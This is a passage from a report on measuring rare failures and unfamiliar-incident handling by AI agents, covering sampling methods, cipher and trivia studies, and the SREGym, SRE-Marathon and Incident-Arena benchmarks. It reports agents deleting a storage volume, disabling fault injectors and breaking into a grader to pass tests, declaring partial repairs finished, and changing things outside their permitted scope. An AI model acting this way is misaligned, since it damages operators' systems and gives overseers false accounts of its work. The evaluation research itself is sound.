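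Liu and colleagues also tested their method on attempts to get Llama-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give harmful answers. For three categories of harm, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell's method. The rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for 10,000 plain samples to serve as the reference.

Liu and colleagues' method has its clearest advantage when someone changes the definition of the event after the test. Because the original model wrote every output, testers can rescore the stored outputs under the new definition. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until the event was almost seven times as common. Estimates from their reused samples were within 1% to 14% of the reference, whereas Angell's method, which had targeted the narrower event, underestimated the frequency by 58%. This matters in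 practice because operators often discover after a real incident that their list of dangerous actions was too short.

Splitting needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, and for many failures nobody can write one down. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn this measure from labeled examples. They tested the method on conversations in which one model spends up to 20 turns trying to persuade another to give an unsafe answer, while a third acts as judge. They derived the measure from the judge's internal activity. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the small difference is weak evidence of accuracy. When the style of attack changed, the error rose to 42% until they recalibrated the method with labeled examples of the new attack.

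These failures were also less rare than they sound, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000, to represent a whole population of users. Their method has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times too high. Someone deciding whether a system is safe needs protection against an estimate that is too low, which Wang and colleagues do not provide.

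Reichherzer and colleagues ran the experiments closest to an agent's work. They further trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write secure code. In one task, the model completes a line of code that compares two secret keys. The comparison should take the same time whatever the keys are, because an attacker can learn about a secret from small differences in timing. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, which does not guarantee constant timing.

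The additional training shifted the model's token probabilities away from the insecure version. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse that shift and continue past the original model until the failure is common. In one batch, 124 of 1,024 completions were insecure. Up to a point, the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly with the size of the reversal. The token probabilities of the sampled failures give the slope of that line, so one batch is enough to extrapolate back to the trained model. The estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements for 37 of 41 targets, with probabilities down to about one in 100,000. Each estimate took up to about 1,000 labeled completions, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

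They also tried importance sampling on the same batches. It was more accurate than extrapolation for one-line completions, where the failure takes a single form. Whole functions can be insecure in several ways, and the altered model did not always reproduce all of them. Importance sampling then made some large errors that extrapolation avoided. Tests of agents may have the same problem, because an agent deleting data can go wrong in more ways than a function comparing two keys.

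### From text to tool-using agents

No model operated a live system in these sampling experiments. In most of them, a model wrote a single story, piece of code or answer, and nothing it wrote changed what it saw next. Wang and colleagues studied conversations that ran for many turns, but the models only exchanged text with each other. An agent handling an incident issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times.

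All these methods require testers to name the event in advance. Before the PocketOS incident, a tester might well have asked how often the agent would drop a database table. The agent instead deleted a storage volume, which even an accurate estimate for dropped tables would not have covered.

A broader definition, such as any destruction of data that the task did not require, needs a person or another model to judge each run. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real failure, and the estimate will mostly measure the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using words, which a program can detect without error. For an agent, commands in a log may work the same way if testers can list the dangerous ones.

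Long agent runs create another difficulty, because each token multiplies the importance weight by another ratio. Suppose that altering the model typically raises or lowers each token's probability by 10%, independently of the others. Over 50 tokens, the weights are still fairly even, and 100 outputs are as informative as about 60 equally weighted ones. Over 1,000 tokens, 100,000 outputs are only as informative as four or five. Yang and colleagues saw no steady decline between 10 and 50 tokens, but an agent handling an incident can easily write thousands. Testers could reduce the problem by altering the model only when it chooses a command, but they would have to know which of those moments matter.

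If a command has the same chance of each result whether the original or the altered model issues it, the probabilities of those results cancel in the ratio that gives the weight. Testers therefore don't need to know how likely a disk is to respond slowly, for example. They do need a realistic copy of the service for the altered model to act on, because they have deliberately made that model more destructive and no operator would let it run in production. For splitting, testers must copy the text and the state of the service, including its databases, queues and pending requests, so that they can continue one half-finished run in several ways.

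The methods a party can use depend on its access to the model. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose parameters are private, so Anthropic could apply Iterative Unalignment to it and PocketOS could not. Most of the other methods for rare outputs work best, or only, with the model's internal activity or token probabilities. Without that access, a customer can vary the incidents, as Eshra and colleagues varied prompts, or split runs using only a score for the behavior, which was the weaker version of Liu and colleagues' method.

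Some results already bear on operational agents. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues included power-seeking actions, and their formula applies to any decision for which testers can measure an elicitation probability. Kim and colleagues found clusters of failures in math problems, which are only indirect evidence that such clusters exist in operations, but testers could look for particular settings, service names or error codes on which an agent fails repeatedly. In nearly all the runaway responses where GPT-5.4 reached the 20,000-token limit, hidden reasoning had used every token and the user would have received no answer. An on-call agent that did the same would keep an engineer waiting during an outage. Reichherzer and colleagues measured a mistake that a coding agent could make in real software, but they tested the model only on completing code, not on choosing what to work on or running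 the result.

The Yang experiments have the rarest events and the largest savings, but they are the furthest from agent work. Their short outputs do resemble a single decision by an agent. Testers could recreate the moment when the PocketOS agent had found the access token and sample only its next command. If each sample took a second, 30,000 would take a little over eight hours on one machine, compared with 104 days for incidents of five minutes each. If no sample deleted the volume, that would show that the agent does so less than once in 10,000 times from that exact position. To get the rate for the whole incident, testers would multiply the rate from that position by the probability of reaching it, do the same for every other position from which the agent could do the same damage, and add the results.

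## Shift ciphers and rare facts: how models do on what they have seldom seen

Testers can test an agent only in situations they have thought to recreate. Choosing those situations would be easier if they knew how much worse language models do on things that seldom appear in their training data. Researchers have studied this with simple ciphers and trivia questions, because they can estimate how often each appears in public text.

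### Why accurate learners memorize

In many large datasets, a few kinds of example appear very often and a great many appear only once or twice. The rare kinds are called the "long tail" of the data. A collection of bird photographs, for instance, might include thousands of close-ups of a common species but only one photograph of a rare species half hidden by leaves.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved that a program learning from such data has to memorize some individual examples to be as accurate as possible. Feldman defines a program as having memorized an example's label if it gives the right label after training on that example but probably would not have done so without it.

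Suppose a program's training data contains one photograph unlike any other. It may be an outlier that will never recur, in which case memorizing it is useless. Or it may belong to a moderately rare kind that makes up about one in n future photographs, where n is the number of training examples. The program can't tell which from one example. Because the moderately rare kinds together account for a substantial share of future photographs, the best policy is to memorize every one-off photograph, even though some will never be useful.

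Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. A program that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than the best possible program.

Memorizing doesn't help a program with kinds of examples it has never seen. By the Good–Turing estimate, these will make up about 17% of future examples. With ten equally common labels, Feldman puts the lowest achievable error at about 15%, which is what a program would get by guessing on the unseen kinds and labeling everything else correctly.

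*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments with images and language support the theory. But the theory assumes that the label for one kind cannot be worked out from other kinds, which is reasonable for bird names. An agent facing a new type of incident might work out the answer from how computers behave in general, in which case Feldman's result would be too pessimistic.

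### GPT-4 and the 25 shifts

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". There are 25 possible shifts, and a person who can undo one can undo them all. But people write about some shifts far more than others. A shift of 13 is a convention on online message boards, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the simplest to explain.

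McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers. Each prompt included the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% for every other shift, including 2% for a shift of 2.

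Difficulty can't explain a collapse in accuracy between shifts of 1 and 3. Sorting tasks also suggest that frequency matters. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For lists of numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, two orders that web text mentions about equally often.

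GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the correct answer was, as well as how common the task was. With the shift fixed at 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of sentences made of jumbled, unlikely words. It also replaced unusual words with more likely ones. When the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed the last word to "own". With a shift of 10, it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the input, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

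McCoy and colleagues explain these errors by comparing the model to someone applying Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. For a correct decoder, only one answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. For a model that has barely learned a shift, the first factor differs less between answers, so the second largely determines what the model writes.

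These scores, now out of date, came from a model that had to answer immediately. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4's average score over all 25 shifts rose to 32% when it wrote out its steps first.

### What reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained specifically to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, whereas GPT-4 managed 3%.

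On harder problems, o1 again did better on common tasks than on rare ones. When every word in a list began with the letter i, it was substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was ordinary text, but did worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the answer was unlikely text. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens on rare shifts, even when its accuracy was the same. An operator could watch for unusually long reasoning, which may be a sign that an agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

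*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) used nonsense words, whose encoded forms no model could have memorized. GPT-4o decoded all 25 English texts with a shift of 3 and 68% with a shift of 9. It decoded only 28% and 32% of the nonsense texts at those shifts, so an unlikely answer lowered accuracy more than a rare shift did. The reasoning model QwQ-32B repeatedly treated its decoded text as a possible mistake because it wasn't English, and ran out of tokens without answering. DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, did the same in the one example Musawi and Lu tried, but eventually gave the right answer.

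R1 was also very uneven. *CipherBank* (2025) gives it scores between 73% and 0.4% on different ciphers, with an average of 26%.

By 2026, models could do far more than solve shift ciphers. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several models a message encoded with a shift of 13. GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all decoded it, but the test was easy because it used one message, the most common shift and an answer in ordinary English. Claude Opus 4.6 did not reply because a safety filter stopped the chat. Anthropic warns on its help page that encoded strings and the identifiers of code changes can set off its filters, and on-call agents often have to read both.

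Much stronger evidence comes from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks described in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026). Five models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. Each also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack, so the models cannot simply have recalled those attacks from training data.

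McCoy and colleagues predicted that rarity would have an effect only on tasks where a model still makes mistakes, so this does not refute them. Shift ciphers may now be too easy to show this effect, and a current test would need harder problems.

### Facts that few documents contain

Reasoning helps less when a model lacks a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

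The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents, about 60% held information relevant to the question. People who could read the background text did best on questions about obscure facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. To test for cause and effect, the team trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few because the first model had rarely known the answers either.

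Accuracy improved slowly as models got larger. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times its actual size, to match people or a strong specialized system on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that training methods stay the same.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of why size helps. In their simplified mathematical model, a network has room for a limited number of features and keeps those with the highest utility,

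u = π × λ,

where π is how often a task appears and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. Suppose the features of a common task have utilities of 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the best feature of a rare task has 0.05. A network with room for four features spends them all on the common task. Only a network with room for five learns anything about the rare one.

They then trained real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and mixed invented tasks into the training text, such as comparing two words in a made-up ranking. The rarest task appeared about once every ten batches of training. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In small models, updates from ordinary text erased what the model had learned from one rare example before the next appeared. Spacing the examples further apart made learning worse even when their total number stayed the same.

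An operator who replaces a large model with a cheaper, smaller one may therefore lose rare skills first, with little change in the average score. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a rare task may be more efficient than enlarging the model. This supports training on synthetic incidents, although the experiments used artificial tasks and models far smaller than today's best.

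For facts, the most practical remedy is to let the model look them up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. An ordinary search program that retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs also helped, though it was slightly worse at finding text about rare facts. For the private faults that engineers fix every month but never describe in public, access to internal documents could matter more than a better model, provided somebody has written the fault down.

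### New parts and new combinations

An incident may be unfamiliar in one of two ways. It may involve an unfamiliar part, such as an in-house database with its own error codes, which is similar to the birthplace example. Or it may combine familiar parts in a new way, as in a retry storm, which is similar to the shift cipher.

An agent can't work out what an arbitrary error code means by reasoning alone. It has to find documentation, read the source code or try something and see what happens. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to decipher text in an unnamed language, with each letter replaced by another. The model could not undo the cipher. When it also received word meanings and examples, it used them to translate the text without decoding it, which would often be good enough for an agent.

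To handle a new combination, an agent must put together pieces it already has. Musawi and Lu found that GPT-4o could have the pieces and still fail to combine them. When asked for a table of letter substitutions followed by the answer, it produced a correct table every time, but with a shift of 9 it got only 2% of the English texts right. It also wrote programs for the cipher that worked every time. An agent that can run its own programs would have had no trouble with these texts, so results for a model alone can understate what an agent can do.

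Memory and reasoning can also work together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, invented tasks used pairs drawn from 100 words, and half of the 10,000 pairs never appeared in training. The larger models also answered the unseen pairs correctly if they had seen enough of the other half. So a model that has learned each of 50 conditions may be able to handle many of their 1,225 pairs without having seen them.

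This is less certain if the conditions interact. Two familiar faults can together cause damage that neither causes alone, and a test has to measure that damage to judge the agent fairly. *SRE-Marathon*, the benchmark with overlapping faults, measures which parts of the system each fault affects on its own but does not repeat the measurement when faults overlap. Its scoring may therefore miss some of the effects that make a combination new.

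### When the common explanation is wrong

The case for expecting agents to cope with new incidents is much stronger than it was in 2023. Current models can find attacks that nobody has published, and agents can also read documentation and run programs. But while a proposed attack on a cipher can be tested by trying it, an agent may have no safe way to test its diagnosis of a live system. Service can also recover for reasons unrelated to what the agent did.

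A strong association with something common can still mislead a model. In the *Rashid* test, the model consistently guessed that enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French were English. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports how six models handled open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect. The models did consistently better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable, which is mildly encouraging for work on computer systems.

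The cipher experiments probably exaggerate the harm of favouring common answers, because the correct answer to a cipher doesn't depend on how common it is. In an incident, suspecting the common cause first is usually right. Suppose a bad software release causes slow responses 1,000 times as often as a faulty clock does, and the agent finds a log entry that is 50 times as likely if the clock is at fault. The release is still the better guess, by 20 to 1. After a second, independent clue of the same strength, the clock becomes the better guess, by 2.5 to 1.

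The agent may stop looking after the first clue, or find the second and explain it away, as GPT-4 did with the owl. QwQ's doubts about its own decoded text suggest that an agent may also reach the right diagnosis and then reject it as too strange. Such a mistake wastes a few minutes if the agent only undoes a harmless release, but the damage could be permanent if the agent goes on to delete something.

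### Holding out whole families of faults

To find out whether an agent can handle new types of incident, testers have to keep entire types out of its training. Suppose an operator has 600 synthetic incidents, 50 from each of 12 types, such as expired certificates, full disks and wrong network settings. Testers usually pick 20% at random for the test and train the agent on the rest. Every type will then almost certainly appear in both sets, so the agent can score well by recognizing each type's usual symptoms.

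In a held-out-family test, testers train the agent on 11 families of incidents and test it on the twelfth. They repeat this, each time with a fresh copy of the original agent, until every family has been held out once. They report the 12 scores separately because an average could hide a disastrous score on one family. To test new combinations, they can train the agent on full disks and expired certificates separately, then test it on both at once.

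How testers group incidents into families matters a lot, because a disk filled by backups is hardly new to an agent trained on disks filled by logs. It also helps to include look-alikes, which have the same symptoms as a family from training but a different cause and safe remedy. These would reveal an agent that has learned to mistake unfamiliar incidents for familiar ones.

A language model's pretraining data probably covers expired certificates, so holding them out removes only the operator's own examples. Testers can partly account for this by testing the agent on the held-out family before and after the operator's training. If training on the other 11 families lowers the score on the twelfth, the agent has become more specialized and worse at unfamiliar incidents.

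*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on how a program's result would have differed under other conditions. To answer, a model must first use the actual result to work out something hidden. Models trained on worked examples planned their answers much less well when the problems differed from those in training, and often took shortcuts that skipped this step. Diagnosis also requires inferring a hidden cause from visible effects, which is a reason to check agents for the same weakness. However, these were coding problems, and the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, which is now old.

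Clark and colleagues see training agents on SREGym, their benchmark of live faults, as a clear next step. Once agents have trained on its faults, high scores on the same families of faults will be weak evidence of how well they handle new families.

Even a perfect result on held-out families supports only a modest claim, because the sample size is 12 families, not 600 incidents. At 95% confidence, an agent that handles all 12 could still fail on about one new family in five. That estimate also depends on the 12 being a random sample of future families, but they are the ones somebody thought of.

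## SREGym: injecting faults into live systems

SREGym is a benchmark of 90 synthetic incidents for agents that diagnose and repair cloud systems. Clark and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, released it in May 2026. The benchmark includes 34 problems from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 13 with kinds of failure not found in either. The strongest agents handled about 60% of the older problems from start to finish, but fewer than 30% of the new ones. This is some of the most direct evidence on how agents respond to unfamiliar incidents, although there are only 13 new problems, and they may be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

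### How SREGym runs and grades an incident

For each problem, SREGym starts a working application, such as a social network or a hotel booking site, and simulates users sending it requests. The application consists of many small services. Kubernetes, the standard software for running such services on a group of machines, starts and connects them and restarts any that crash. SREGym then introduces a fault, and the agent has 30 minutes to find and repair it. The agent can run commands that change the system and see what happens, whereas benchmarks built from recorded outages only let it read old telemetry.

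Clark and colleagues programmed 47 kinds of fault, including wrong network ports, missing settings, buggy code and disk errors. Pairing each kind with every component it could affect gives 3,623 possible incidents, and the 90 problems cover only 2.5% of them. In half the test runs, SREGym also adds noise, meaning small, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. Two of these start every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes.

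The agent first submits a diagnosis and later reports that it has finished the repair. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the component where the fault began and avoided blaming healthy ones. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and that the application works again. A run is an end-to-end success only if both the diagnosis and the repair pass. AIOpsLab instead splits each incident into four tasks and scores them separately, so a wrong diagnosis need not affect the repair.

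### A failure that outlasts its trigger

A retry storm is one kind of metastable failure, which continues after its trigger has ended because the system's own response keeps it going. SREGym produces a storm in the hotel booking application in three steps:

1. It changes the settings so that services wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply from one another and resend an unanswered request up to 30 times.
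2. It raises the traffic to 3,000 requests a second, which leaves the application little spare capacity.
3. It briefly keeps the processors busy with other work.

During the third step, replies take longer than 50 milliseconds, so the services start resending requests. If they resend every request 30 times, 3,000 requests a second become 93,000, which is enough to keep replies slow after the other work has stopped.

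All of SREGym's metastable problems combine a bad application setting with a limit on resources such as processor time or memory. The setting's effects show up in traces, but the limit produces no errors, and an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. Agents reliably found the setting but almost never the limit, and they never identified how the two interact. In the one run where Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found the limit, it dismissed the setting as a side effect. Agents sometimes restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the built-up requests.

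In another metastable problem, a bad setting makes programs spend too much time reclaiming unused memory. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services. It concluded that someone had slowed the network with netem, a Linux tool for simulating poor connections, and proposed removing a network rule that did not exist. People use netem mostly in tests, so the agent may have been guessing how a tester would cause a delay instead of looking for the usual causes in production.

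### Defects, symptoms and shortcuts

Many benchmarks create faults with chaos-engineering tools, which kill programs, drop network packets or use up processor time. Clark and colleagues object that these tools inject symptoms rather than defects. If a tool is dropping packets, the application contains nothing to repair, and the only real remedy is to stop the tool. An operator learns little from watching an agent do that, because most real outages aren't caused by such a tool. SREGym mostly makes changes that an engineer could reverse. For instance, it cuts off a service by giving it the wrong port number, which the agent can fix by restoring the right one.

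Agents can also pass some tests without solving the problem. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent can find and switch off the programs that inject the faults. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) explains that ITBench counts an incident as resolved when its alert clears, and AIOpsLab when every service is up. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent could pass by repeatedly restarting services, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. SREGym hides its injection programs from the agent and checks the state of the application itself.

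Agents have also found less obvious shortcuts. While Fu and colleagues were developing their own benchmark, an agent exploited a flaw in the test environment and ran code on the part of the system that did the grading. A production system has no injector to disable or grader to break into, so a score that depends on either shortcut doesn't show how well an agent would handle real incidents.

### From older problems to new failures

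Clark and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), and Stratus (a research agent for incident response). Each agent attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded end to end, with the number of problems in brackets.

| Agent and model | Older problems (34) | Similar problems (43) | New failures (13) | New failures with noise (13) |
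|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 58.9 | 17.9 | 10.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 | 70.5 | 28.2 | 48.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 15.4 | 17.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 |

The 43 similar problems are new, but they use the same families of fault as the older problems, in different applications or components. Agents did about as well on them as on the older problems, so an unfamiliar application did not lower the scores much by itself. Having seen the solutions is also unlikely to be the only reason the agents did well on the older problems.

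The new failures involve hardware, the operating system or several interacting causes. All four end-to-end scores fell sharply on them. Claude Code's score fell because its rate of correct diagnoses dropped from 74.5% on the older problems to 38.5% on the new ones, although its repair rate rose slightly, from 71.6% to 74.4%. For Codex and for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, the share of successful repairs also fell, by about 25 percentage points.

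### How much thirteen problems can show

Each score on the new failures comes from 39 runs, three per problem, but runs of the same problem are not independent tests. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic diagnosis program five times on each of 21 SREGym faults. For each fault, it either passed all five times or failed all five times. That program follows mostly fixed steps, so its results probably vary less than an agent's.

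If an agent were equally consistent, its 39 runs would be worth only 13. For a drop from p₁ on the 34 older problems to p₂ on the 13 new ones, the 95% margin of error would then be about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/34 + p₂(1 − p₂)/13).

For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, the drop is 46 percentage points, but it could be anywhere from 19 to 72. The range is 17 to 68 for Codex and 3 to 62 for Claude Code. If all the runs were independent, Claude Code's range would narrow to 16 to 50. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is very uncertain.

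Claude Code's results with noise add to the doubt. It succeeded on 48.7% of the new failures with noise, 20 points more than without it, although noise should make an incident harder. It scored 52.0% on the older problems with noise, so the drop in that condition is only 3.3 points. Averaged over both conditions, the drop is 18 points, which is within the cautious margin of error.

Even a precisely measured drop would not show that unfamiliarity caused it. "New" here means new to the benchmarks. Researchers published a paper on metastable failures in 2021, so the models' training data very likely covers them, including retry storms. The new failures may also be harder to diagnose. Hardware problems leave fewer clear traces in an application's telemetry, and when a failure has two causes, a diagnosis that names only one loses marks.

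Testing human engineers on the same problems would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. If engineers did equally well on the old and new problems, the agents' drop would be stronger evidence that agents cope badly with unfamiliar problems. If the engineers' scores fell just as much, difficulty would be the better explanation. DBA-Bench, which Fu and colleagues cite, shows that such comparisons are possible. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

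*Exo* (2026) tested whether an agent improves with practice. The agent learned from 21 SREGym incidents and then handled 20 others from the same fault families in different applications. Its median diagnosis time fell from 81 to 53 seconds, and its accuracy stayed about the same. It spent much of its practice building a tool that lists unhealthy components, recent changes and suspicious log lines in one step. This tool may help less with failures that leave other kinds of evidence, and the experiment did not include new fault families.

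### The first plausible cause

One SREGym problem makes a disk occasionally return errors when programs read files. The databases on that machine crash with an "input/output error" message. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times without noise, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22, where the passing score is 0.78. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or an application that handled errors badly. None mentioned that the hardware might be defective or suggested checking the disk.

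Clark and colleagues point out that a human engineer would routinely run disk checks in this situation. The simulation may be unfair in one respect, because the physical disk was presumably healthy and its health report might have shown nothing wrong. But the agents didn't check, even though the error message had already given them reason to suspect storage.

In many other runs, the agents settled on the first anomaly that could explain the failure, whether or not it was related. In one problem, the part of a shopping site that serves web pages was missing a setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that part. Stratus settled on a different service with a low memory limit, and Claude Code settled on something odd in the software that collects traces.

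Agents sometimes saw evidence of the real cause but kept their first explanation. In a problem where a database had the wrong password, agents often decided that another program was crashing for lack of memory. They had noticed that this program could reach the database over the network but could not open a working connection, which suggests a login problem. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that sets the password several times as a possible cause but still chose the memory explanation. A low memory limit is a common cause of crashes, so it was a reasonable first guess, but the agents should have kept investigating.

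Agents sometimes repaired the system despite a wrong diagnosis. They succeeded in 22% to 62% of these runs, depending on the agent and the noise, compared with 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis. In some runs, the agent used a remedy that works for many causes, such as a restart. In others, it noticed that the failure was continuing and formed a new hypothesis. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

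This is mildly good news, since an agent may be able to end an unseen incident without understanding it. But each extra attempt is another change to a live system, and the agent at PocketOS had also only guessed the cause of the problem it was trying to fix. According to Fu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, SREGym doesn't check for damage elsewhere, so a run could count as a success even if the agent left several needless changes behind.

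### Sixty faults in an hour

An agent in SREGym starts work knowing that something is wrong, but in *SRE-Marathon*, from September 2026, it has to find that out from a stream of alerts. About 60 faults hit one application within an hour, with about 6 active at once on average and 10 or 11 at the peak. Every two minutes, the agent gets 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes.

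The mix of faults comes from a 2022 study of incidents at a large cloud service. Code bugs make up 27.0%, failures in systems that the service depends on 16.4%, infrastructure 15.8% and deployment 13.2%, with smaller shares for configuration, databases or networks, and authentication. This mix makes the benchmark closer to a real operating distribution than a list of problems that designers found interesting. But the study sets only the shares of these seven broad categories. The designers chose the individual faults and deliberately made them overlap far more than faults do in a typical hour of production.

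An agent earns a third of the credit for a fault by linking it to an alert, another third by naming the service and the change responsible, and the rest by repairing it. Later steps count only if the earlier ones succeeded, and attempting a forbidden operation halves the whole score. Keep-agent scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts by fixed rules and then calls a language model, in this case Kimi K2.5. It located 49% of the faults but repaired fewer than 2%. The next best method, a set of fixed rules with no language model, scored 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

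The repair rates are low partly because the agents had little time. On SREGym, Codex averaged about 6 minutes to repair a single failure without noise, Claude Code 12, and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 more than 22, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. Many of SRE-Marathon's faults would have disappeared before such an agent finished, even if they had come one at a time. Overlapping faults probably lower the rates too. A simpler agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the full test, but the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

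SRE-Marathon also compares the harm to users with the harm in a run where nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine language-model methods increased the harm, one by 3% and the other four by 24% to 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same five reduced it by 6% to 23%. These figures come from one schedule of faults per application, and results can vary widely between schedules. One agent that averaged 25.4 points in the main test scored 7.3 and 17.0 on two other schedules. The comparison with doing nothing is still worth copying, because an agent can always leave the system alone when it does not understand an incident.

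### Repairs that have to last

Incident-Arena, which Fu and colleagues released in October 2026, has only 20 problems but checks repairs more strictly. It uses an online shop and a business management system that businesses run, and a workplace chat service that the team built. The agent has an hour and limited permissions. After it stops, a program grades the repair without using a language model. The program watches the application under traffic for three minutes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the data is intact and that the agent changed nothing outside the permitted scope.

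Ten models made 3,000 attempts. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed about 65% of the time. More reasoning did not reliably improve the pass rate. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, going from the lowest to the highest raised the average pass rate by 4.6 points, with an interval that includes zero, and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

Agents usually took the first correct action within a few minutes. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of these passed. In about half of the 41% that failed, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue of old requests was still draining or damaged records were still in place. Nearly all the others failed a safety check. Some agents set a connection limit correctly and then raised it too far.

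In 595 attempts at problems with several faults, agents made only part of the reference repair, and in 549 of those they declared the job finished. This looks much like the tendency Clark and colleagues saw to settle on the first plausible cause. In 448 attempts, the agent failed after changing something it was not permitted to change, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. Anyone giving an agent access to production would probably want to know that number before the pass rate.

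The 20 problems are too few and too similar to represent production systems in general. Thirteen of them use the chat service, and the kinds of fault differ between applications, so it is hard to separate the effect of the application from the effect of the kind of fault.

### Perfect scores from newer models

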